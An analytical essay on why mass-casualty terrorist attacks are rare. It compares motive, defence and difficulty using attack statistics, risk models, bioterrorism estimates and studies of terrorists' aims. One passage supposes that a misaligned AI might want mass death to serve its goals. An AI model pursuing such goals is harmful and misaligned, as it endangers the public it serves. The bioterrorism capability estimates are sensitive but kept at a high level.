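# Why mass-casualty attacks are rare: few people who want them, or defences that stop them

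## What needs explaining: means of mass killing that go unused

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack that kills or injures many people. Such attacks are rare, although there are many means by which a few people could kill hundreds or thousands. These include military weapons and explosives, disease-causing organisms, toxic chemicals, nuclear and radioactive material, aircraft and other large vehicles, and the computers that run industry and public services. Some jobs also provide the means. Airline pilots, for example, are responsible for many lives every working day. Hardly anyone uses any of these means for mass murder. One explanation is that almost nobody able to do so wants to. Another is that guards, screening, policing and similar defences stop the people who try.

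In May 2010, days after a car bomb failed in New York's Times Square, the American security writer Bruce Schneier addressed this question in an essay, *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* Schneier asked why the United States had been so safe since 2001 when terrorism looks easy, with weapons and crowded places both easy to find. The essay gives three reasons. Attacks are harder than films make them look, because plotters have to bring together people, a plan and materials, and keep a conspiracy going among a hostile population. There are also far fewer terrorists than the political talk of the time implied. And small attacks no longer served Islamist terrorists, who after 2001 needed something spectacular to impress their supporters.

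Schneier's last answer, that only spectacular attacks are worth the trouble, works less well for mass killing. If it were right, committed groups should have been aiming at very large attacks, but those are the rarest. Schneier gave no data for the claim, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how he knew what impressed the terrorists' funders. The other two answers hold up better, though the essay doesn't separate difficulty from policing. A long plot with many members is hard to manage, and it also gives the police more chances to make an arrest.

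In 2026, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Manheim's answer was that most people do not want to do it: "They're busy." The article adds that people with the motive seldom have the expertise. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. Batalis concluded that, with so few cases, it is very hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else holds people back.

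### The record, and where to draw the line

Terrorist attacks as a whole are numerous. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to Our World in Data. The university's yearly count peaked in 2014 at about 17,000 attacks and over 44,000 deaths, then fell to about 8,500 attacks and 20,300 deaths by 2019 (Maryland Today, 2020). According to Human Progress, the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, an annual report from the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives 2,944 incidents and 5,582 deaths for 2025, the lowest since 2007.

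Part of that drop may come from the change of source, because databases differ a good deal. Small Wars Journal notes that one centre in the US State Department documented over 60,000 incidents between January 2018 and June 2025, or about 8,000 a year. All of these counts still show thousands of attacks a year, averaging two or three deaths each.

The attacks are also unevenly spread. In 2025 Pakistan had 1,045 incidents, more than a third of the total, and the whole of the West had 57 deaths. In 2019 Afghanistan had 41% of the world's terrorism deaths. Much of this violence happens in wars and insurgencies, where many people want to kill. Peaceful countries are harder to explain, because they have plenty of destructive means but very few attacks.

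*A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks*, a 2025 article in Perspectives on Terrorism, shows that how common mass-casualty attacks appear depends on the threshold used to define them. It also finds that some features of countries and groups are associated with both large and small attacks, and others with only one of the two. Findings about what drives ordinary terrorism may therefore not hold for mass-casualty attacks.

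The size of the threshold effect is easy to see in Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues (2021), in *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks*, who sorted 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 by the number of dead. Half of the attacks killed nobody. Adding up their categories from the top gives these totals:

| Threshold | Attacks, 1970–2019 | Share of all attacks | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 death | 73,701 | 43.9% | about 1,470 |
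| More than 10 deaths | 6,345 | 3.8% | about 127 |
| More than 50 deaths | 554 | 0.33% | about 11 |
| More than 100 deaths | 149 | 0.09% | about 3 |

A mass-casualty attack happens somewhere about every three days if the term means more than ten deaths, and three times a year if it means more than a hundred. There were also 360 attacks that each injured more than a hundred people. The totals leave out state-sponsored attacks, and the number of dead is unknown for about 5% of the events.

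A low threshold can also make the wish to kill many people look common. A dataset of nearly 3,000 incidents of terrorism and targeted violence in the United States from 2023 to 2025 counts an attack as mass-casualty at four victims. By that standard, nearly half of the perpetrators intended a mass-casualty attack, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S.* Setting out to shoot four people is different from wanting to kill thousands, and the figure doesn't measure how many people want that.

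### Why a quiet decade says little

Terrorists murdered 3,577 people on US soil from 1975 to 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers*. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council's *The state of terrorism, 25 years after 9/11* (2026), so they account for more than four-fifths of those deaths.

Deaths per attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare, but far less rare than a bell curve would allow. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world from 1968 to 2007. The largest, in New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people in their data. The next largest, in Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500.

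The death tolls of past attacks can help show whether the 2001 attack was an outlier. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the data fit a power law, in which the probability of exactly *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, with α about 2.4. The probability of *at least* *x* deaths then falls roughly as *x*^−1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. The probability would fall much faster under a bell curve, so the power law leaves a real chance of catastrophic attacks.

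To turn this into a probability, Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data and drew a random sample from the rest, with repeats, so each sample differed slightly. They fitted the tail to that sample and calculated the chance of an attack at least as large as the one removed. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. In the basic version, the chance *q* that any one deadly attack kills 2,749 people or more is about 0.000027, or one in 37,000. The chance of at least one attack that large among *n* attacks is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, or about 30% for 13,274 attacks.

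Other curves fit the data about equally well but gave different estimates. A log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, gave a chance of 11%. A power law with a flexible starting point gave 35%, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. Their overall estimate was therefore an 11–35% chance of at least one attack on that scale somewhere in the world over the forty years.

The same estimate implies a 65–89% chance of no such attack in forty years. If the risk had been spread evenly, the chance of none in a single decade would have been 90% or more. A decade without such an attack is therefore likely even when the danger is real, and can be explained without a loss of motive or an improvement in defences.

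Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as the one in New York between 2012 and 2021. Their models put it at 19–46% if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and at 64–94% if there were 10,000. No such attack occurred, even though terrorism peaked in the middle of that period. This is weak evidence that the heaviest of their tails was too heavy, because at the lower rate a decade without such an attack was more likely than not under all the models.

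In *Editorial*, a note that accompanied the paper, Paddock (2013) reported that discussants had questioned the method's assumptions that attacks are independent of one another and come from the same unchanging distribution. Clauset and Woodard agreed that it would be foolish to believe these assumptions in a strong sense, but thought them good enough for the whole world over decades. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published reply, objected to predicting rare events from past history alone.

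*Countering Terrorism*, a Brookings book on why counterterrorism policy is so hard to get right, calls mass-casualty attacks "exceedingly rare" and criticises the US government for responding to September 2001 as though it were the start of a trend. It expresses doubt that democracies can treat such events as outliers. Clauset and Woodard say that the attack was not an outlier. The disagreement is one of emphasis, because an attack can fit the long-run pattern without being a sign that more are on the way.

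Two limits of the estimate matter more for explaining why attacks are rare. The first is that its data contain only attacks that took place, under whatever policing and security existed at the time. Clauset and Woodard say that their probabilities take past prevention as given, so the curve cannot show how much of the rarity is due to defences. The second is that the attacks in the tail mostly used ordinary weapons. Of the 149 deadliest attacks that Tin and colleagues counted, 46 were mainly bombings and 43 were armed assaults. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size, so a curve fitted mainly to attacks with bombs and guns is a poor guide to them.

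### Motive, defence and difficulty

Suppose nobody has burgled a particular house in twenty years. The explanation could be a lack of motive, defence or difficulty. Perhaps nobody in the neighbourhood wants to steal, so the motive is missing. Perhaps there is a defence, such as good locks or an alarm box on the wall that sends burglars elsewhere. Or perhaps the only thing worth taking is a grand piano on the third floor, which is difficult to steal even though nobody put it there to stop thieves.

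A motive for mass killing is a desire, strong enough to act on, either for mass death itself or for something the attacker will accept mass death to get. In the second case, the attacker may have nothing against the victims. Defence is anything people set up to stop an attack or limit its harm. Some defences work by denial, which makes an attempt fail whatever the attacker wants, as a strong lock does. Some work by deterrence, which leads the attacker to choose not to try, as a visible burglar alarm does, and so depends on what the attacker fears and values.

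Difficulty covers obstacles that nobody deliberately created, such as scarce skill, unreliable methods and the strain of working secretly in a group. These obstacles hampered the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people but might have killed hundreds. A capable actor is a person, group, state or AI with the skill and access to use a destructive means. Insiders, whose jobs give them that access, face far fewer obstacles than outsiders.

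An attempt is a plot that has gone past talk to concrete preparation, whether it succeeds, fails or ends in arrest. Most attempts fail or are stopped by police, according to Brookings, so a list of completed attacks understates how many people have tried. The size of this undercount is one point on which the two explanations differ.

The reason mass-casualty attacks are rare matters because a new kind of actor might have the motive that people lack. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could have that motive if mass death served its goals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has raised a different worry, that AI could give skill to people who already want to kill. If attacks are rare because few people want them, decades without a catastrophe are no reason to feel safe from a misaligned AI. Much of the protection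 should carry over if defences are the reason, provided they also hold against an attacker more able than any they have met so far. The attacks would also still be difficult to carry out, though how much that helps depends on how capable the AI is.

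## How rival explanations fit the same record

Under the scarce-motive explanation, so few capable people attempt a mass-casualty attack in any year that attacks would be rare even if defences were weak. Under the defence explanation, a fair number try, and defences stop nearly all of them. Under the difficulty explanation, a fair number try and many get past the defences, but their methods then nearly always fail. Successful attacks would be rare in all three cases, so their rarity is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

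The differences are easier to see if the number of attacks is written as a product:

successful attacks per year = *N* × *m* × *d* × *w*

*N* is the number of capable people, *m* is the share of them who make an attempt in a year, *d* is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences, and *w* is the chance that the method then kills at least as many people as the chosen threshold. Deterrence lowers *m* but not *d*, because people whom the defences deter never make an attempt. *N* excludes people without the skill to try, so *w* reflects only the difficulty that remains for those who have it.

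### One attack a century, three ways

The numbers in this table are invented. They only illustrate how the product behaves.

| | Scarce motive | Strong defences | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who attempt in a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts per year | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of getting past defences | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
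| Chance the method works | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **0.01** | **0.01** | **0.01** |
| Chance of success for one added actor who is certain to try | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every column gives one successful attack a century. In the column where motive is scarce, someone attempts an attack about once every ten years, and one attempt in ten succeeds. In the other two columns, there are ten attempts a year, and one in a thousand succeeds.

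The last row adds one actor who is certain to attempt an attack this year and is about as capable as everyone else. This actor's chance of success is *d* × *w*. Where motive is scarce, that is 10%, and the expected number of attacks that year rises from 0.01 to 0.11. Where defences are strong or attacks are very difficult, the expected number rises only from 0.01 to 0.011. The same actor would therefore add much more danger in the society where motive is scarce than in the other two, though all three have identical histories.

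Strong defences and difficulty both give an ordinary newcomer a 0.1% chance of success, but they differ for an actor whom no defence could stop. That actor would succeed 20% of the time in the strong-defences column, 200 times as often as the ordinary newcomer, but only 0.2% of the time in the difficulty column, twice as often.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates a product of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), for the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people in the world (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000) could do the laboratory work and get past the practical obstacles, including screening and the police. This count therefore already excludes people whom defences would stop. Righetti puts the share who would try in a given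 year at about 0.3 in a million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and lower among everyone else. A successful release would have about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Together, these estimates give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with an interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a median estimate of 0.1%.

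These estimates describe a world where motive is scarce, even more so than in the invented one. Righetti estimates that a biology PhD who tries has about a 20% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, then a 65% chance of getting past the practical obstacles. With the 20% chance of an epidemic, one additional PhD who was certain to try would have a 2.6% chance of causing one. That is about 17 times the yearly risk that Righetti attributes to everybody now alive. The result depends heavily on the tiny share who try. Righetti rates the public evidence on that share as low, and says that experts disagree about it and that national security agencies may have private data.

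*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology. Its author thinks that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. David Manheim's view, that most people are busy with other things, fits the historical record just as well.

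### What a run of quiet years rules out

No individual or small group has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon. The blogger jefftk (2023) notes in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that the anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group. Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for working out how much a record with no events can show.

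Take 80 years, roughly the time since the Second World War, and suppose that each year carries the same chance *p* of such an attack, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. A high *p* makes so long a quiet spell unlikely, so the next step is to find the *p* at which its chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^80 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives 80 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/80, or 3.75% (the exact answer is 3.7%). In general, if *n* years pass without an event, the yearly chance is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This means that if the true chance were higher than 3/*n*, *n* years without an event would occur less than one time in twenty.

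The upper limit of about 4% a year is loose, since it allows an attack every 25 years or so. A yearly rate of 1%, as in all three invented cases, would produce 80 years without an attack about 45% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 years without an attack.

The calculation also treats 1950 and 2025 as equally dangerous. But jefftk argues that the number of graduate students able to make a pandemic weapon has been growing quickly. If so, the older years are weak evidence about the present.

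Even with a constant rate, the limit applies only to the whole product. With 100,000 capable people, *m* × *d* × *w* has to be below about four in ten million, but any one of the three could be as high as 1 if the others were small enough. The limit would be met with no defences and methods that never fail if attempts came less than once in 25 years, and also with a thousand attempts a year if fewer than one in 25,000 succeeded.

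A well-known bet shows how little a correct forecast would settle between the explanations. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that regulations would be enforced no better than drug laws. In terms of the product, Rees expected *N* to be large and defences to be unreliable.

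*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men's joint account of their bet, reports Pinker's argument that few people are eager for senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a disease. Pinker also pointed out that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Because his argument multiplies the effects of motive, difficulty and defence, a win for Pinker would not show which of them had prevented the million casualties.

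Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties. In January 2021 Rees and Pinker agreed to wait before settling their bet, because they could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had called a laboratory leak more likely than not. In December 2024 Ridley wrote that he expected Pinker to win because the agencies would say nothing, although Pinker himself put the chance of a leak at 60%. A win for Rees on those terms would not have been evidence about motive, because a laboratory can leak a virus without anyone intending harm.

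### Counting what did not succeed

Failures are more informative. Over 80 years the three invented cases would produce these totals, on average:

| Expected over 80 years | Scarce motive | Strong defences | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Stopped by defences | 4 | 796 | 400 |
| Past the defences, but the method fails | about 3 | about 3 | about 399 |
| Successful attacks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

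Every row except the bottom one helps to choose between the explanations. A long list of attempts would be strong evidence against scarce motive. The causes of failure would then separate the other two explanations, because strong defences should lead to hundreds of arrests, and difficulty to hundreds of attacks that were carried out but failed. Counting foiled plots can overstate the effect of defences relative to difficulty, though, because police may arrest someone whose method would never have worked.

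Investigators can also measure the chance of getting past defences without waiting for an attacker, by red teaming, in which people play the enemy and try to win. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends it as a fairly cheap way for officials to learn what they have overlooked about their opponents, but warns that it reveals vulnerabilities without directly showing which defences to pay for. The results apply best to attackers who resemble the testers, so a defence that a skilled team beats half the time might still stop nearly every real plotter.

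Insiders provide more direct evidence about motive. They face few obstacles, so *d* and *w* are both fairly high for them, and the rate of attacks per insider is not far below the share who attempt one. If millions of insiders work for decades and almost none attack, probably almost none want to. How well this applies to outsiders depends on whether people with the skill and the job are less inclined to kill than everyone else.

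Real counts are harder to interpret than the invented ones. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a risk assessment that lists 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism from 1972 to 2014, or about one a year of each. The crimes caused one death in all, and only one of the terrorist incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anybody. That incidents far outnumber deaths is only weak evidence against the view that few people want mass-casualty attacks, because the incidents include hoaxes and threats, which are not attempts as defined here, and an attempt to infect one person doesn't show whether the attacker wanted to kill thousands. Even the raw count is uncertain, since other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

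Secrecy also distorts the numbers. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Righetti warns that such databases probably overrepresent successes, because successes are easier to observe than failures. If many failures go unrecorded, more people want these weapons than the databases suggest, and defences and difficulty together stop more of them than anyone has counted.

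### When the factors are not independent

Multiplying four averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated. The same issue has caused a long argument over a shorter formula that US officials have used: Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the harm it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, says that several important methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect were based on this formula.

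The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes breaking risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence as suitable in principle. However, it calls risk a function of the three, which is a weaker claim than calling it their product. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a defender of the product formula, points out that the formula omits correlations between its terms, and that these can reverse its ranking of risks.

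Ability is an obvious source of correlation, because a person who is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one attacker in a hundred is highly able and has a 90% chance of getting past the defences and a 90% chance of making the method work. The other 99 have a 1% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is just under 2%, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall success rate of about 1 in 2,800. The true rate is about 1 in 120, because the able attacker passes both stages 81% of the time and accounts for nearly all the successes.

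Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations, and so is probably better than average and has a better than average chance at the eleventh. Righetti's estimate of the chance of getting past the practical obstacles therefore applies only to people who would already have succeeded in the laboratory, and is higher than the estimate for people in general. The correlation between skill and motive could have the opposite effect. If skilled people are less likely than others to want mass death, multiplying the averages overstates the risk.

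In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built this kind of correlation into a model of biological risk. Their risk chain is a series of steps, all of which an actor has to pass. The chance of passing a step depends on the actor's power, roughly its resources and skill, and follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, then climbs steeply and levels off near one. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and a few very strong ones. If an actor has chance *s* of passing each of *k* equally hard steps, its chance of passing them all is *s*^*k*. The steps are independent for any one actor, but they are correlated across the population because a strong actor has a better chance at every step.

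The number of steps then matters a great deal. If 100 weak actors each have a 50% chance of completing each step and one strong actor has a 95% chance, each weak actor completes ten steps about one time in a thousand and the strong one does so 60% of the time. The strong actor therefore accounts for about 86% of the expected successes. With only two steps, each weak actor succeeds 25% of the time, and together the weak actors account for more than 96% of the expected successes.

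Those numbers are only illustrative, but *Who Should We Fear More* finds the same pattern in general. A biological attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor than a weak one, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, so strengthening a defence at an easy step would achieve little while a much harder step remained. These findings concern only what actors can do, and a powerful government that has no wish to start an epidemic adds nothing to the risk of a deliberate one.

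The newcomer's 0.1% chance of success in the first table, under strong defences or great difficulty, assumes average ability. If that average includes a few very able people whom little would stop, a newcomer as able as they are could succeed most of the time, even though nearly everyone who had tried before had failed.

Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can also wait until a target is weak. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is above some minimum. A more patient attacker sets a higher minimum, waits longer and succeeds in a larger share of attempts. The success rate therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, so a high rate doesn't prove that the defences are weak.

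In one of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of working and B with a 60% chance. Without further information, the attacker always chooses B, so an attempt is certain and succeeds 60% of the time. If the attacker can find out in advance whether each plan would work, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that both would fail, in which case the attacker doesn't attack. The chance of an attempt drops to 72%, but every attempt succeeds.

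Motive and defences are the same in both situations, but an analyst who compared the two would see fewer attempts and more of them succeeding, and might well conclude that motive and defences had both weakened. On Brown and Cox's own figures, the chance of a successful attack has risen from 60% to 72%, so they seem wrong to treat the fall in attempts as good for the defender.

The US Department of Homeland Security made a mistake of this sort in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, according to the National Academies. The assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm an attack would do. Real attackers choose what to do based on the defences and the likely results.

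Difficulty can reduce the number of attempts in the same way. As jefftk argues, some people believe that the planet would be better off without humans, and would regard an attack that killed only thousands as pointless suffering. They have no reason to attempt anything until a method exists that could kill everyone, so until then a society with many such people would have the same record of attempts as one with none. If the method became easier, *w* and *m* would rise together, and attacks would increase much faster than a fixed share of attempts would predict. A low number of attempts can therefore mean that few people want mass death, or that some do want it but have concluded that an attempt would not work.

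## What terrorists and mass killers want

The number of attempts each year depends on how many capable people want something an attack would bring them. Few killers want death for its own sake, and only some of their other aims require thousands of deaths. Four motives cover nearly all known cases: sending a message, killing as many enemies as possible, ending civilisation or humanity, and getting personal revenge or fame. An attacker can have more than one.

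### Messages, enemies, revenge and fame

Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known claim about the first motive. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975), he argued that terrorists get their power from fear and publicity, and that most have no interest in mass destruction. *Catastrophe Update*, a later article about his work, quotes his summary that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976), he added a practical reason for terrorists to avoid mass casualties, which could turn the population against them.

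For a group like this, killing thousands of people would be counterproductive. If it wants prisoners released or troops withdrawn, it needs enough violence to get on the news, but it also needs sympathisers who will keep sheltering and funding it afterwards.

Bruce Hoffman, a former RAND colleague, challenged the maxim almost twenty years later, and by 2006 Jenkins had revised it himself. His *The New Age of Terrorism* lists the restraints that had once kept death tolls down. Terrorists had a sense of morality and a self-image to protect. They also wanted to hold the group together, keep their supporters and avoid outrage that would lead to a crackdown. These restraints had weakened as conflicts dragged on and the more squeamish members left. It took more deaths to make the headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political programmes. Jenkins now thought that many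 terrorists wanted both a large audience and many deaths.

Jenkins noted that the death tolls of the worst attacks rose from tens in the 1970s to hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. Some of that rise could have happened without a change in what terrorists wanted. Under the power law Clauset and Woodard fitted, ten times as many attacks would make the deadliest one about five times as deadly. Jenkins also thought some groups were still killing fewer people than they could. Even jihadists who believed that God wanted unbelievers dead argued about how many Muslim bystander deaths were acceptable, and about whether beheadings did their cause more harm than good.

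People who hate a whole people have a more direct reason to want mass death, though they often want an audience too. In May 2026 attackers struck a mosque in San Diego. A livestream showed the attack, and investigators attributed a 75-page document to the two teenage suspects, according to Texas Public Radio's *For far-right extremists, the rise of a new enemy* (2026). One of them had written that Jews were the main enemy and that women came next. Killers of this kind want their own people to survive, so a weapon that would kill both sides, such as a highly contagious disease, would defeat their purpose.

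Groups with maximalist goals, such as overthrowing the government or founding an empire, carry out deadlier attacks than groups with limited goals, such as a change of policy or more autonomy. Talibova and Wayne (2017) found this in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, which compared 69,540 attacks by 600 groups from 1970 to 2015. The maximalist groups' attacks were deadlier even though these groups aimed more often at governments than at civilians.

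They argue that no government will agree to its own overthrow, so a maximalist group gains little by slowly wearing it down. It does better with a dramatic attack that provokes a harsh response and so brings in recruits. If that is right, the deaths are still partly a message, in this case to potential supporters. The finding also doesn't show that these groups want thousands of deaths, because the maximalist category includes ordinary rebels who want to replace a government and then run the country.

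Revenge and fame are more personal motives. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes two recent American school shooters who left behind a mixture of racial hatred, despair and admiration for earlier mass killers, whose ranks they hoped to join. A larger death toll might well bring such a person more fame, but only if enough people survive to remember it. Revenge usually has a narrower target, such as a school, a workplace or a family, and anger is unlikely to sustain months of technical work. Angry people use whatever they already have, as when a South Korean policeman killed more than 50 people in 1982, without preparation, after an argument with his girlfriend.

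Mass killing therefore undermines the aims of most political violence. It helps attackers driven by hatred up to a point, and may help those who want fame. Only someone who wants to end civilisation or humanity needs to kill on the largest scale.

### Easy attacks that hardly anyone makes

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern tries to infer what terrorists want from how few people they kill. Individuals with no organisation and little preparation have killed dozens of people in a day, yet terrorist groups, some with money, training and years to plan, often kill nobody. Gwern argues that either the groups are incompetent or killing isn't what matters most to them. Incompetence could explain one group's record, but it is hard to believe that nearly all terrorist groups have been incompetent for centuries.

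Gwern also doubts that terrorists mainly want to spread fear. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed few people, but Gwern remembers them as at least doubling the terror that followed the September attacks. If that is typical, small, random, repeated attacks would frighten people more than a spectacular one, yet groups seldom choose them. Gwern argues that people join terrorist groups largely for social reasons. Elaborate plots are exciting to plan with friends, while patient, solitary work would "spoil the fun".

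The argument infers what terrorists want from what their attacks achieve, so it works only if terrorists know what would be effective and are able to do it. A group that the police are hunting can't train freely and has members who might talk, whereas a lone killer has neither problem. The defence and difficulty explanations therefore also predict poor results. The rarity of simple attacks is better evidence. Some kinds of attack need almost no skill and give the police almost nothing to notice, so they should be much more common if many people wanted to kill strangers.

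The sociologist Charles Kurzman argues in *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (2011) that Islamist terrorist groups attract few recruits. Militant leaders had told Muslims for decades that fighting was a personal religious duty, but by his calculation fewer than 1 in 15,000 Muslims had joined them over 25 years, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 since September 2001. The leaders constantly complained about the shortage. US officials testified that the 2001 attacks used 19 hijackers because the organiser could not find and send any more.

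Kurzman gives several reasons why so few Muslims join global terrorist campaigns. Most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians. Much of the support that does exist is closer to fashion than commitment, like wearing a picture of Che Guevara. Local movements such as Hamas and the Afghan Taliban also compete for recruits who might otherwise join a global campaign. Opinion polls are a poor guide to how many people will become attackers. In a 2006 survey, 24% of Americans thought that attacks on civilians were justified, and almost none of them can have gone on to carry one out.

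By Kurzman's count, fewer than 200 Muslim Americans had taken part in violent plots since 2001, most of them overseas. That count includes plots that the authorities foiled, so arrests can't explain why it is so low. Kurzman concludes that there was little violence mainly because millions of people never plotted any, although he accepts that nobody can know how many plotters remain hidden.

Kurzman reports that the armed wing of Hamas had grown to about 1 in 100 residents of Gaza, a thousand times the worldwide rate of recruitment since 2001. The comparison is loose, because joining an armed movement in a local conflict is different from volunteering to kill civilians abroad, but it suggests that circumstances can make people far more willing to fight.

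Ideas can spread quickly too. In 2006 a graduate drove a car at students on Kurzman's campus in North Carolina, injuring nine and killing nobody. Kurzman thought the driver was the first American Muslim to try this, and by 2011 knew of only two possible imitators. In 2016 a driver killed 86 people in Nice, and by the following year several more such attacks had taken place. Cars had been just as easy to get in earlier decades, but more people had started to think of them as weapons and use them that way.

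### Sixty thousand sympathisers

In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Jenkins used survey and casualty figures to illustrate how few people who sympathise with jihadists carry out attacks. In surveys, about 5% of America's estimated 3.3 million Muslims had a favourable view of violent jihadists, which he took to mean roughly 60,000 adult men. Jihadist attacks in the United States since September 2001 had killed about five people each. If all 60,000 men had carried out an attack of that size, they would have killed 300,000 people. If one in a hundred had, they would have killed about 3,000, similar to the toll of the September 2001 attacks.

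In nearly 16 years, 25 people did. That is 1 in 2,400, or about 0.04%. (The article gives a percentage roughly a hundred times smaller, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

Defences explain part of this. Jenkins says that police and federal investigators thwarted more than three-quarters of the plots, most of which involved one person. If the 25 attackers came from about 100 plotters, there was one plotter for every 600 of the 60,000 sympathisers, and one attacker for every four plotters. If police had instead stopped nine plotters in ten, there would have been 250 plotters, or one for every 240 sympathisers, and one attacker for every ten plotters. In both cases, the drop from sympathisers to plotters is much larger than the drop from plotters to attackers.

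This overstates the case for scarce motive. A favourable answer to a pollster is weak evidence that someone wants to kill, and a smaller starting number would shrink the first factor. Some of the people who never plotted may also have wanted to but feared arrest, so the first factor may partly reflect deterrence. Jenkins thinks arrests probably did deter others, though he says nobody can prove it. He also thinks fear of informers keeps conspiracies small. On the other side, he notes that some of the thwarted plots would never have led to an attack, so the second factor may be too large as well.

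The attacks were also small. A plot to kill thousands would usually take longer and involve more people, which would give the police a better chance of stopping it. We therefore can't assume that the factor of four applies to mass-casualty attacks.

Jenkins explains the first factor by saying that approving of violence is different from being willing to commit it, and only a tiny share of people with extreme views ever act on them. It is hard to talk someone into murder from a distance, especially when they are likely to die doing it. The internet also lets people take part in their imagination. They can make threats and cheer each other on, then "turn off the computer and get a beer".

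### Why organised groups hold back

Established groups have members who have already decided to kill, so the reluctance of ordinary sympathisers can't explain these groups' restraint. In *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, the terrorism researcher Forest (2012) asks why only a handful of the hundreds of terrorist groups in the past century have used, or tried to use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Forest divides the possible reasons into practical constraints, which correspond to difficulty and denial, and strategic ones, which concern whether such an attack would help the group.

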